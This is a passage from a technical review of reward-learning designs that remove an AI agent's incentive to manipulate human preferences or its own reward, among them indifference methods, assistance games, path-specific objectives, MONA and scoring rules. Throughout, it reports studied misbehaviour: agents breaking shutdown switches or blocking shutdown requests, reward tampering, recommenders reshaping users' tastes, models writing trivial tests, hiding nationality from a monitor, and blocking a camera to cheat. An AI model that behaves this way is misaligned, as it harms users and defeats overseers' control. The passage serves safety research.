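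To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π. In each possible environment μ, the reward function is the one that the agent would have learned by following π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h_n | π, μ) P(R | h_n, ρ)

The right side doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. The counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, uses the same idea.

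The default policy may not do the job well. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people over 18 and later serves drinks. It loses a point each time it asks for identification and each time a human inspector corrects a wristband. It gains a point for serving anyone who has a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it averages about 0.5 points per visitor. If it gives everyone a wristband, it averages 0.99, because inspectors check only one visitor in a hundred.

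The designers can instead reward the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identification. This default policy would reveal who is an adult, so the robot does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. Actually checking everyone would be a poor policy because the robot would lose a point each time.

Armstrong and colleagues show another way to remove the algebraic incentive, without asking what would have happened. After each action, they add a correction to the learned reward function so that its average stays where the default policy would have put it. This can produce strange reward functions. Suppose the mother always says "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father, "doctor" gives an equal mixture of the two reward functions,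 while "banker" gives 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which penalises the child for anything a doctor would be rewarded for. The correction makes the process unriggable, but the child can end up with a reward function that neither parent recommended.

One problem with counterfactual learning is that the agent needs an accurate model of what would have happened under the default policy, which nobody will observe. Another is that the agent gains from evidence about that hypothetical, however it gets the evidence. For example, an agent unsure of what a person would have written in the envelope might read the person's private letters or press them for an answer.

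Even with a perfect model, the agent may change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. Without an AI assistant, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An assistant that maximises the preferences he would have had without it will therefore encourage him to become a poet, which turns him into someone who doesn't want to be one. The assistant gets no reward for changing his preferences. The change is a side effect of giving him what he wanted.

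### Assistance games

The most studied form of uninfluenceable reward learning doesn't require anyone to choose a default policy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot does best by learning about it from the human's actions. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

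In one of their examples, the human and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the robot doesn't know which value is correct, its best choice is to make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. If the human's two items reveal θ, the robot makes 90 of the preferred kind, worth 81.

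The learning is uninfluenceable because θ is drawn at random at the start of the game, together with the initial state of the world, and the rules provide no way to change θ afterwards. The robot's actions affect how much it finds out about θ but not what θ is.

Without that assumption, the robot could gain as much by influencing the human's preference as by learning it. Suppose the human values both items equally, so θ is 0.5, but a sales pitch for paperclips would raise it to 0.9. If the robot's reward is based on the new θ, the pitch lets it increase that reward from 50 to 81 by making 90 paperclips. Under the original θ, those paperclips are worth only 45, so the human has lost 5. Basing the reward on the original θ would remove the robot's gain, but the robot would then keep serving the old preference even if the human had changed their mind for a good reason.

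Later work studies larger and more flexible games, but the assistant still cannot influence θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 possible values of the reward parameters, which the game still draws once at the start. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), preferences can differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Carroll and colleagues object that real preferences change, partly because of what AI systems do, and that methods that assume otherwise can reward AI systems for influencing those preferences.

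A robot can also learn riggably when θ is fixed, if it misreads the human. Suppose again that θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that anyone who has heard the sales pitch makes paperclips regardless of θ. A robot that understands this learns nothing from the human's choice after the pitch, so its estimate of θ stays at 0.5. A robot that treats the choice as sincere always raises its estimate to 0.9. It then makes 90 paperclips and values them at 81, although they are worth 45 on average.

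An optimal player of the game would not make this mistake, because it uses the same model to predict the human and to interpret what the human does. If a developer builds separate models for prediction and interpretation, the robot could predict how well the pitch works but still count the result as evidence. The martingale check would detect this, because the robot could predict which way its estimate would move.

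### When people can amend the process

All of these designs require people to settle in advance how the agent will learn. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. If people can replace the process after seeing how the agent behaves, the agent's behaviour affects which process they choose. Designers would also have to define terms such as "parent" and "asking" precisely enough for the agent to apply them. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some process could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and amend.

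Counterfactual learning leaves little room for amendments, because the agent treats a real person's instruction only as evidence of what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this makes the method unsuitable if people want actual control over the agent.

An alternative is to let people change the reward function and remove the agent's stake in the change. In Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the starting point is a conflict between the values an agent has now and the ones it will learn, which gives it a reason to manipulate the learning. Armstrong's solution is an "indifferent" agent. Armstrong and O'Rourke develop the idea with a compensatory reward, which the agent receives at the moment its reward function changes from R to R′:

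C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the best expected reward the agent could still have got under R, and V(R′) is what it now expects to get under R′. The two V(R′) terms cancel, so the agent's expected total is

V(R′) + C = V*(R)

If someone changes the agent's reward function from R_B to R_D in the parent example, the agent receives 9 in compensation and expects a further reward of 1, for a total of 10, the same as it would have got as a banker. For a change in the other direction, C is −9, which cancels the agent's gain.

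Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, if the change comes at a set time, the agent maximises R before it and R′ after it. Before the change, its total depends only on R. Afterwards, it has already received the compensation, so only R′ is left to maximise. The concert robot's compensation falls by one point for every wristband that will let it sell a drink later, so it goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. It still serves anyone who has one.

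The agent is indifferent to a change in its reward function, but also to losing the possibility of that change. Suppose a gridworld agent's user has a switch that would change the agent's reward function from R_B to R_D, and the agent can save a move by driving over the switch's cable and breaking it. The agent expects the same reward whether or not the switch works, so it saves the move. It also has no reason to keep the stethoscope intact for use after the change, because until then it acts as if R_B will always be its reward function.

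The compensation itself is just as unprotected. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent could delete C without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε)V(R′), so the agent keeps a small share ε of its reward under the new function. This makes C more stable but brings back a small reward for influence. In the concert example, the robot would go back to giving everyone a wristband if ε were above about 0.003, because inspectors catch so few of its mistakes.

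A more recent design gives the agent a slight reason to accept changes. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lets the agent refuse any update to its goal at no cost, then pays it for each action as if it had refused:

reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

Q is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. Hudson gives the example of an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. Pressing a button off the direct route would block such requests. If the designer only forbids refusals, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards shutdowns, the agent goes back over the tile until it gets a request.

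Under Hudson's reward scheme, pressing the button only wastes time, because the agent's reward is calculated as if no shutdown will happen. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown request, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It goes straight to its target and shuts down if asked. Hudson trained agents in gridworlds to behave this way. Hudson also found that including a version of the idea in a prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

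Hudson's agent won't give up any reward to block an update, but according to a footnote in the paper, its objective doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when the agent loses no reward by doing so. Designers therefore have to make the agent lose at least a little reward if it disrupts the update channel. If something else breaks the channel, the agent has no incentive to repair it, because its reward is the same as if updates could never reach it.

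## Can an objective leave out the effects that run through a person's preferences?

A writing assistant can earn a high rating because its draft is good, or because its earlier drafts have changed the user's taste. Counterfactual reward learning removes the reward for changing the user's taste by fixing which preferences the assistant has to learn. Several other methods change how the designer calculates the reward, so that a better rating counts only if it came from a better draft. To use these methods, the designer first has to tell the two causes of a high rating apart.

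### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. One node is the agent's action, another is its reward, and the rest are things in the world that may matter. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. The writing assistant needs only three nodes:

draft → taste → rating

draft → rating

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent in such a diagram can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the action through that variable to the reward. The user's taste lies on such a chain, so the assistant may have an incentive to control it.

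Suppose the user would now rate a plain draft 7 and an ornate one 5, but reading ornate drafts would raise the rating for ornate ones to 9. The assistant then does best by writing ornately. Now imagine that the same ornate drafts went to a user whose taste had developed as if the drafts had been plain. The rating would be 5 instead of 9. Because the two ratings differ, the assistant has what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the user's taste. In symbols, an agent has this incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is an action d for which

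E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d.

A chain of arrows makes an incentive possible but doesn't prove that one exists. If the user gave every draft full marks, the assistant would gain nothing by changing the user's taste. The diagram also doesn't show how large the incentive is, whereas the difference in G measured the reward for influencing a forecast. The test also ignores side effects. If ornate drafts changed the user's taste in furniture too, the assistant would have no control incentive over that taste as long as no rating depended on it.

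*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. An intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether controlling a variable would change the reward of an optimal policy.

To remove the incentive, the designer has to stop changes in the user's opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for the user's actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then adds nothing to the recommender's reward. The model has to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

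### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can alter their own reward function. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of future rewards

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

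so it gains by making Θ_t easier to satisfy. Under current-reward optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent simulates possible futures and judges them all by its current reward function. This requires a model of the world and a reward function it can apply to imagined states.

Their example is a small grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

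A current-reward agent's behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a corrected reward function would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it will keep pursuing its present goal, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it gets corrected on the way and collects diamonds. These are deductions about optimal agents, not results from training.

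The second agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The reward function must depend only on the state of the world, and it must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Privacy is plausible for a reward function stored in a computer file but not for a person's preferences. For example, a user who comes to love ornate prose may write more letters, which gives the assistant more drafts to be rated on. The assistant could then gain by changing the user's taste, even if it judges every draft by the user's original taste.

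Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also preserve bad ones. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. If the system maximises his reward as he experiences it, it converts him whenever there are at least three rounds. If it judges everything by his initial preferences, it leaves an unconverted Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

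### Holding preferences to their natural course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, allow preferences to affect the rest of the world. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for what its action achieves by every route except those through the delicate part. For an action a, it is the expected value of

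U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the course that the user's preferences Z would have taken after a default action ā. Everything else responds to the action that the agent is considering. The formula also needs an assumption about how the agent will act later.

The designer can estimate the natural course of preferences in three ways:

| Baseline | Preferences used in the calculation | What the designer must know |
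|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would follow from a trusted default policy | How the whole system would respond to that policy |
| State | Those that a rule predicts from the present ones | How preferences usually develop |
| Fixed | The present ones | What the preferences are now, and that they would change little |

Current-reward optimisation is a special case with a fixed baseline, and counterfactual reward learning is one with a policy baseline.

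Experiments alone aren't enough to do these calculations beyond a single time step. The designer needs to know how a user would respond to the results of one action if they had the preferences that a different action would have produced, and no user is ever in both situations. A simulator can combine the two situations, but its output depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check against real users.

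Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

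They also tried all three baselines in the news-recommender simulation built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender earn loyalty by serving users well. Averaged over 100 runs, each baseline slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time.

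None of the baselines stopped the change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand competing pressures. They also give an example where stability fails because the content a user finds most interesting happens to be radicalising.

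### Putting a price on the shift

Because removing the incentive leaves side effects, a designer might prefer to measure how far preferences move and penalize that movement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this in two stages.

The designer first trains a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's preferences at the next step, and a formula turns those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the records. The designer can then simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

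The second stage compares the simulated preferences with "safe" ones. Let r(u, π) be how engaging the items chosen under recommender π would be to a user with preferences u. The measure of the shift is the sum over time of

r(u_π, π) − r(u_safe, π)

where u_π are the preferences that the recommender produces. One version of u_safe is the user's initial preferences, u₀. Another is the preferences u_rnd that the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The training objective adds up

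r(u_π, π) + ν₁ r(u₀, π) + ν₂ r(u_rnd, π)

with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Despite the name "penalty", this is a weighted sum of engagement under three sets of preferences. The first term still pays for influence, so larger weights on the other two dilute the incentive without removing it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict, and so more rewarding, in some regions of preference than in others. The table shows the total rewards when the recommenders trained directly on these users and gave the three terms equal weight. The short-horizon recommender maximised only immediate engagement.

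| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty moved users' preferences into one small region and earned the most engagement. The content it showed them would have been worthless to them under their initial preferences. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommender's higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was trained on exactly that sum. However, users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to both safe versions.

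The method depends heavily on the learned model of users. When the recommenders trained on simulated choices from that model, the penalised one still scored far higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A designer relying on the model would have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the worse one. With real users, nobody could check the estimates against true preferences, because those can't be observed. The designer also has to supply the formula that links preferences to choices.

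### Rewarding only the next step

The short-horizon recommender in the table shifted preferences much less than the long-horizon one, because it gained nothing from a user who would be easier to please later. But an agent that cares only about the next reward can't make useful plans either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to put the planning into the reward. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

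r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to predict that usefulness without seeing what the action leads to.

Using the diagram test, they prove that the agent has no control incentive over any later state or reward. They acknowledge that it still has a control incentive over the present approval, for example by making a human overseer think well of a bad action. They say the method therefore can't prevent sycophancy, which needs only one step. It also can't prevent the writing assistant from influencing the user's taste if a single draft both changes that taste and receives the rating. A short horizon removes the incentive to change the user's taste only when the change would raise the reward in a later step.

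Two of the experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for valid tests and another if the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with the short-horizon method earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

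In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only its summary. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With the short-horizon method, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

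The hidden signals returned when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on the outcome of each summary. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward as approval, and the model learned to influence the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance how good an action is, which also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see.

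Building such an overseer may take considerable resources. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a third environment from the original work, a grid where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the published results, ordinary training produced this cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With perfect approval, cheating fell to 0 per cent and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9 per cent. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

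The language-model experiments show that shortening the horizon can stop a model from setting up a later reward. They involved programs and loan decisions, so they don't show what the method would do to a user's preferences.

### One recommender, five objectives

A two-day example shows how the methods differ. A recommender earns 1 for each click, and its user now clicks cooking videos with probability 0.6 and game shows with probability 0.4. On the first day, the recommender can show one of three things:

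- a cooking video, which leaves the user's taste unchanged
- a game show, which raises the chance of a click on another game show to 0.9
- a poll about favourite dishes, which the user answers with probability 0.5, earning a click and raising the chance of a click on the next day's cooking video to 0.9

The poll helps the recommender learn the user's taste, while the game show changes that taste. Each entry below is the score for a first-day choice, assuming the best second-day choice follows when the second day affects the score.

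| Objective | Cooking video | Poll | Game show | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on both days | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.30 | Game show |
| Path-specific, with today's taste fixed | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Poll |
| Penalised, average of the three terms | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.02 | Poll |
| First day's clicks only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Cooking video |
| First day's clicks plus an overseer's forecast for the second | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Poll |

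In the penalised row, showing game shows on both days scores 1.30 under the taste that results, 0.80 under today's taste and 0.97 under the taste that a random recommender would produce. If the second and third scores each had less than about 7 per cent of the first score's weight, the recommender would choose the game show again. In the last row, the overseer doesn't foresee the change in taste. An overseer who foresaw it and approved of anything that brought more clicks would also favour the game show.

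The path-specific choice is only as good as the designer's model. Suppose the model learned from past users to predict each day's clicks from what the user saw the day before. It then gives a second game show in a row a click probability of 0.9, which includes the first show's effect on the user's taste. The game show's score goes back up to 1.30 while the other two scores stay the same, so the recommender has its original incentive again.

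Now suppose the model is right but the user already clicks game shows with probability 0.8. The game show is the best choice under all five objectives, because it is what the user most wants to see, and the user's taste for it then rises to 0.9 as a side effect. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures whether the user would have liked the same videos without the influence, not how far the user's taste has moved.

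With the original probabilities, suppose an autoplay feature will run game shows overnight and change the user's taste in the same way. The recommender could switch autoplay off without penalty. But because the calculation holds today's taste fixed, the recommender scores the same either way and has no reason to act. The next morning, it starts from the new taste and shows the user a game show.

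## Do the scoring constructions work when the target is human preferences?

Path-specific objectives and preference penalties both need a model of how a person's preferences would otherwise have developed. The scoring constructions for forecasters avoid this requirement by using a lottery, a rival or a second outcome, so it would be useful if they also worked when the target is a person's preferences.

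Nobody seems to have published a test of the scoring constructions on human preferences. Hudson lists predicting human preferences in RLHF as one use for competing predictors, but tested them only on small simulated problems. The theorems below come from published work. The examples that apply them to preferences are new derivations unless a source is named, and nobody has checked them against real people or trained models.

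### From satisfying someone to scoring a forecast

A scoring rule rewards a forecast, whereas an assistant usually has to do something for a person, such as booking a holiday. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, show that the second problem can be turned into the first. Take any decision in which an agent picks an action d, the world turns out to be in state e, and the agent receives u(d, e). Now ask the agent for its beliefs q̂ about e instead, carry out the action d*(q̂) that would be best if those beliefs were right, and pay the agent

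S(q̂, e) = u(d*(q̂), e)

This is a proper scoring rule because a false report can only replace the action that the agent thinks best with one that it thinks no better. The function G for this rule gives the expected utility of the best action under a belief q. Chen and Waggoner also show the converse, that every convex G corresponds to some decision problem. They credit the idea to 1971 work by Leonard Savage.

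Let e be the preference that a person turns out to have. If an assistant acts on its estimate of e and its reward is the action's value to the person, it is receiving a proper score, even though nobody asked it for a forecast. The score is usually not strictly proper, because many slightly different beliefs lead to the same action.

Suppose the person will have either preference A or preference B. Serving A to someone who wants A is worth 10, serving B to someone who wants B is worth 1, and serving the wrong one is worth nothing. If A has probability q, the best expected reward is

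G(q) = max(10q, 1 − q)

= (1 + 9q) − min(1 − q, 10q)

The first bracket is what the assistant would get if it always knew the preference. The second term is what it loses by having to guess. Chen and Waggoner treat e as something nature picks, but suppose this assistant can raise q from 0.5 to 0.9. The first bracket rises from 5.5 to 9.1 because the person is more likely to have the preference that yields more. The loss from guessing falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the person is easier to predict. G therefore rises from 5 to 9. Of that gain, 3.6 is a reward for making the person easy to satisfy and 0.4 is a reward for making them predictable.

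Both rewards appear separately in the literature on recommender systems. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) discusses the reward for making users predictable. Carroll and colleagues concentrate on the reward for shifting users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some preferences are easier, they write, because more content may exist for them and because people with strong tastes may engage more than people with neutral ones.

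In this example, asking the person which preference they have raises the assistant's expected reward from 5 to 5.5, while changing the person increases it by eight times as much. Hudson raises a related objection to utility scores, which reward an expert with the decision maker's own utility. These scores can fail when outcomes change the decision maker's utility function or ability to report it honestly.

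### Subtracting the best possible result

The larger reward comes from the difference between 10 and 1, so a designer might subtract from the assistant's reward the most that anyone could have achieved for a person with that preference. The shortfall is called regret. An assistant that knows the preference and serves it perfectly gets 10 − 10 = 0 under A and 1 − 1 = 0 under B, so it gains nothing by moving the person from one to the other.

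If the assistant has to act before it knows the preference, the subtraction leaves a reward of −min(1 − q, 10q). This removes the reward for making the person easy to satisfy, but not the reward for making them predictable. For example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 still gains the assistant 0.4. Subtracting G(q) would remove both rewards, but the designer would need to know q, which takes repeated observations, as estimating the divergence does.

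Real assistants also make mistakes when they know what the person wants. Suppose one achieves 90 per cent of the maximum whatever the preference. It gets 9 out of 10 under A, a regret of 1, and 0.9 out of 1 under B, a regret of 0.1. When scored on regret, it gains 0.9 by pushing people from A towards B. Under the ordinary reward, it would gain 8.1 by pushing them from B towards A. Subtracting the maximum therefore shrinks the reward for influence and reverses its direction.

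The size of the incentive depends on the assistant's skill. An assistant that achieves a share c of the maximum gains 9c under the ordinary reward by moving a person from B to A, and 9(1 − c) under regret by moving them from A to B.

| Share of the maximum achieved | Gain from moving a person to A, ordinary reward | Gain from moving a person to B, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 0.9 |
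| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 7.2 |

An assistant early in its training is near the bottom of this table. A regret objective would therefore give it the strongest incentive to influence people while it was still bad at serving them, and the incentive would weaken as the assistant improved. It is an open question whether a habit of influencing people, learned early, would weaken too.

The nearest published subtraction avoids this problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward subtracts what the agent itself expects to earn under the new reward function, rather than the attainable maximum. The 90 per cent assistant expects 9 under A and 0.9 under B, so the result is zero in both cases, as it would be for an assistant of any skill. But the designer has to know what the agent expects, because Armstrong and O'Rourke say the calculation must use the agent's model of the world even where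 it differs from the true one. Suppose the designer assumes 90 per cent throughout, while the assistant expects to achieve 95 per cent under A and 80 per cent under B. The assistant then expects 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 under A and 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 under B, so it expects to gain 0.6 by pushing people towards A.

Exact indifference is fragile in another way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a similar compensation for an AI system that people may want to shut down. If the compensation equals what the system would expect after reaching the state where people can press the button, the system may still avoid that state. If it equals what the system would have expected had it avoided shutdown, the system is exactly indifferent, and the theory often doesn't determine which action it will choose. The same would be true of an assistant that was exactly indifferent between A and B, so a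 small error in the subtraction could determine what happened to the person.

### The scale is a choice

A designer who doesn't know the agent's expectations can instead rescale the rewards so that the assistant earns the fraction of the maximum reward it achieved. An assistant that achieves 90 per cent of the maximum under each preference then gets 0.9 under both, which removes the gap.

But it is unclear why a perfect result should count the same under A as under B. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the technical side of this difficulty. Multiplying a reward function by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every regret ten times larger. Dividing the regret by the maximum reward removes the dependence on scale, but the result then depends on where the zero is. If we add 9 to every reward under B, the assistant gets 9.9 out of 10. It then misses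 1 per cent of the maximum under B and 10 per cent under A, so it again gains by pushing people towards B.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* then defines a "proportional regret" that neither change affects. One formula with this property divides the shortfall by the distance between the best and worst possible results, so the worst result affects the score. Suppose people with preference B find one film unbearable, at −9, while people with preference A find it worthless, at 0. Results under B then range from −9 to 1, so a shortfall of 0.1 counts as 1 per cent, against 10 per cent under A. The assistant therefore gains by pushing people towards B, even though it would never show anyone the film.

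We can't determine the scale of a person's rewards from their behaviour, because they would make the same choices whether we wrote those rewards as 1 or as 10. Yet the scale sets how much their preferences before the change count relative to their preferences after it. Carroll and colleagues compare weighing one person's preferences at different times to weighing different people's preferences, but say it is harder because an AI system can influence which preferences the person comes to have.

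Even an agreed scale removes the incentive to influence people only if the assistant serves both preferences equally well. If it scores 0.90 under A and 0.95 under B, it gains 0.05 by pushing people towards B.

### People who are easier to understand

The estimated divergence has the same weakness when the predictor is imperfect. Because it penalizes ignorance, it can give an unsure predictor a reason to change a person's preferences, just as it gave one a reason to avoid an action.

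Suppose a person with complex tastes will choose X with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and the predictor can't tell which. It reports 0.5, and the expected squared gap between its report and the true probability is 0.04. A person with simple tastes will choose X with probability 0.8 or 1, and again the predictor can't tell which. It reports 0.9, and the expected squared gap is 0.01. If the predictor can turn the first person into the second, perhaps by recommending the same few things for months, it gains 0.03.

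Under the plain Brier score, the two cases average −0.25 and −0.09, a difference of 0.16. The correction therefore removes about four-fifths of the reward for influence in this example, leaving a reward of 0.03 for making people simpler. This remaining reward would matter most where simplifying someone is easier than understanding them. Learning the complex person's tastes completely would gain the predictor 0.04, only slightly more than it gains by changing them.

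It is hard to see how any adjustment to the reward could remove this problem. Suppose a rule makes an assistant indifferent between people having preference A and preference B, given what it knows now, and also rewards it for learning more about A. Once it has learned something about A, it gets a higher reward than before if people have A and the same reward as before if they have B, so it now gains by pushing people towards A. The designer could restore the balance by lowering the reward for A, but this would remove the reward for learning.

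The argument assumes that knowing about A earns reward only if this person ends up with A. But a designer could also test the assistant on records of other people, whose preferences it can no longer affect, and reward it for understanding them. The assistant would then have an incentive to learn about A whether or not this person ended up with A. The people in the records would have to be similar enough to this person for the knowledge to apply, and the records would contain nothing about new tastes.

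The divergence estimate also needs independent outcomes, and one person's choices are rarely independent, because people remember what they chose last time. The assistant might also influence the pattern by encouraging someone who picks X half the time to alternate. If it then reports 0.5, the estimated divergence (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f) is always 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, whereas without the influence it would have averaged zero. The assistant gains 0.25 by encouraging alternation, even though the person still picks X just as often.

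### The conditions behind the other constructions

Each of the other constructions has its own conditions. The middle column of the table lists what each method needs, based on published proofs where they exist. The last column gives conclusions derived from examples like those above, except for the three-option limit, which is a published theorem.

| Construction | What it needs | Status when the target is a preference |
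|---|---|---|
| Regret | An assistant that performs perfectly (no published proof for this use) | Rewards an imperfect assistant for pushing people towards preferences with less at stake |
| Corrective reward | The agent's own expected reward | Indifferent at any level of skill, but sensitive to small errors |
| Estimated divergence | Repeated independent outcomes and a forecaster that knows the probabilities | Lowers the reward for influence but still favours simple tastes |
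| Competing predictors | Equal knowledge and no collusion | Fails if one predictor can influence the person without the other knowing |
| Lottery | A known, positive probability for every action | Usable across many people if every action is harmless |
| Conditional forecasts | A listed action that carries all the influence, with no hidden common cause | Fails if people read the forecast or choose for themselves |
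| Steeper scoring rule | Two outcomes and a limit on influence | Fails with three or more options |

The assumption that competing predictors have equal knowledge is least plausible when influence is greatest. Suppose one predictor is the assistant that talks to the user, and its rival is given only the user's profile. The assistant persuades the user, raising the chance of X from 0.5 to 0.9, and reports 0.9. The rival still reports 0.5. Under the Brier score, the assistant beats the rival by 0.16 on average, the same amount it would have gained from persuasion with no rival. A designer could show the rival the whole conversation. If the rival then also reports 0.9, the gain disappears, and the assistant is rewarded only for persuasion too subtle for the rival to detect.

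Hudson's theorems also assume that the decision maker has a complete and consistent ranking of the possible results, and that this ranking stays fixed while the predictions come in. If the predictions are about what the decision maker will want, reading them could change the ranking.

Competition can be used to compare services as well as forecasts, and unlike regret it doesn't require the designer to calculate a maximum. Suppose two assistants each plan a holiday for the same person, and each scores the value of its own plan minus the value of the other's. If both achieve 90 per cent of the maximum, both score zero under A and under B, even though neither plan is perfect. If one achieves 90 per cent and the other 80, the better one wins by 1 under A and by 0.1 under B. It therefore gains 0.9 by pushing the person towards A, and its rival gains the same amount by pushing the other way. Someone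 would also have to estimate what the second holiday would have been worth, since the person can take only one.

### Trying things on people

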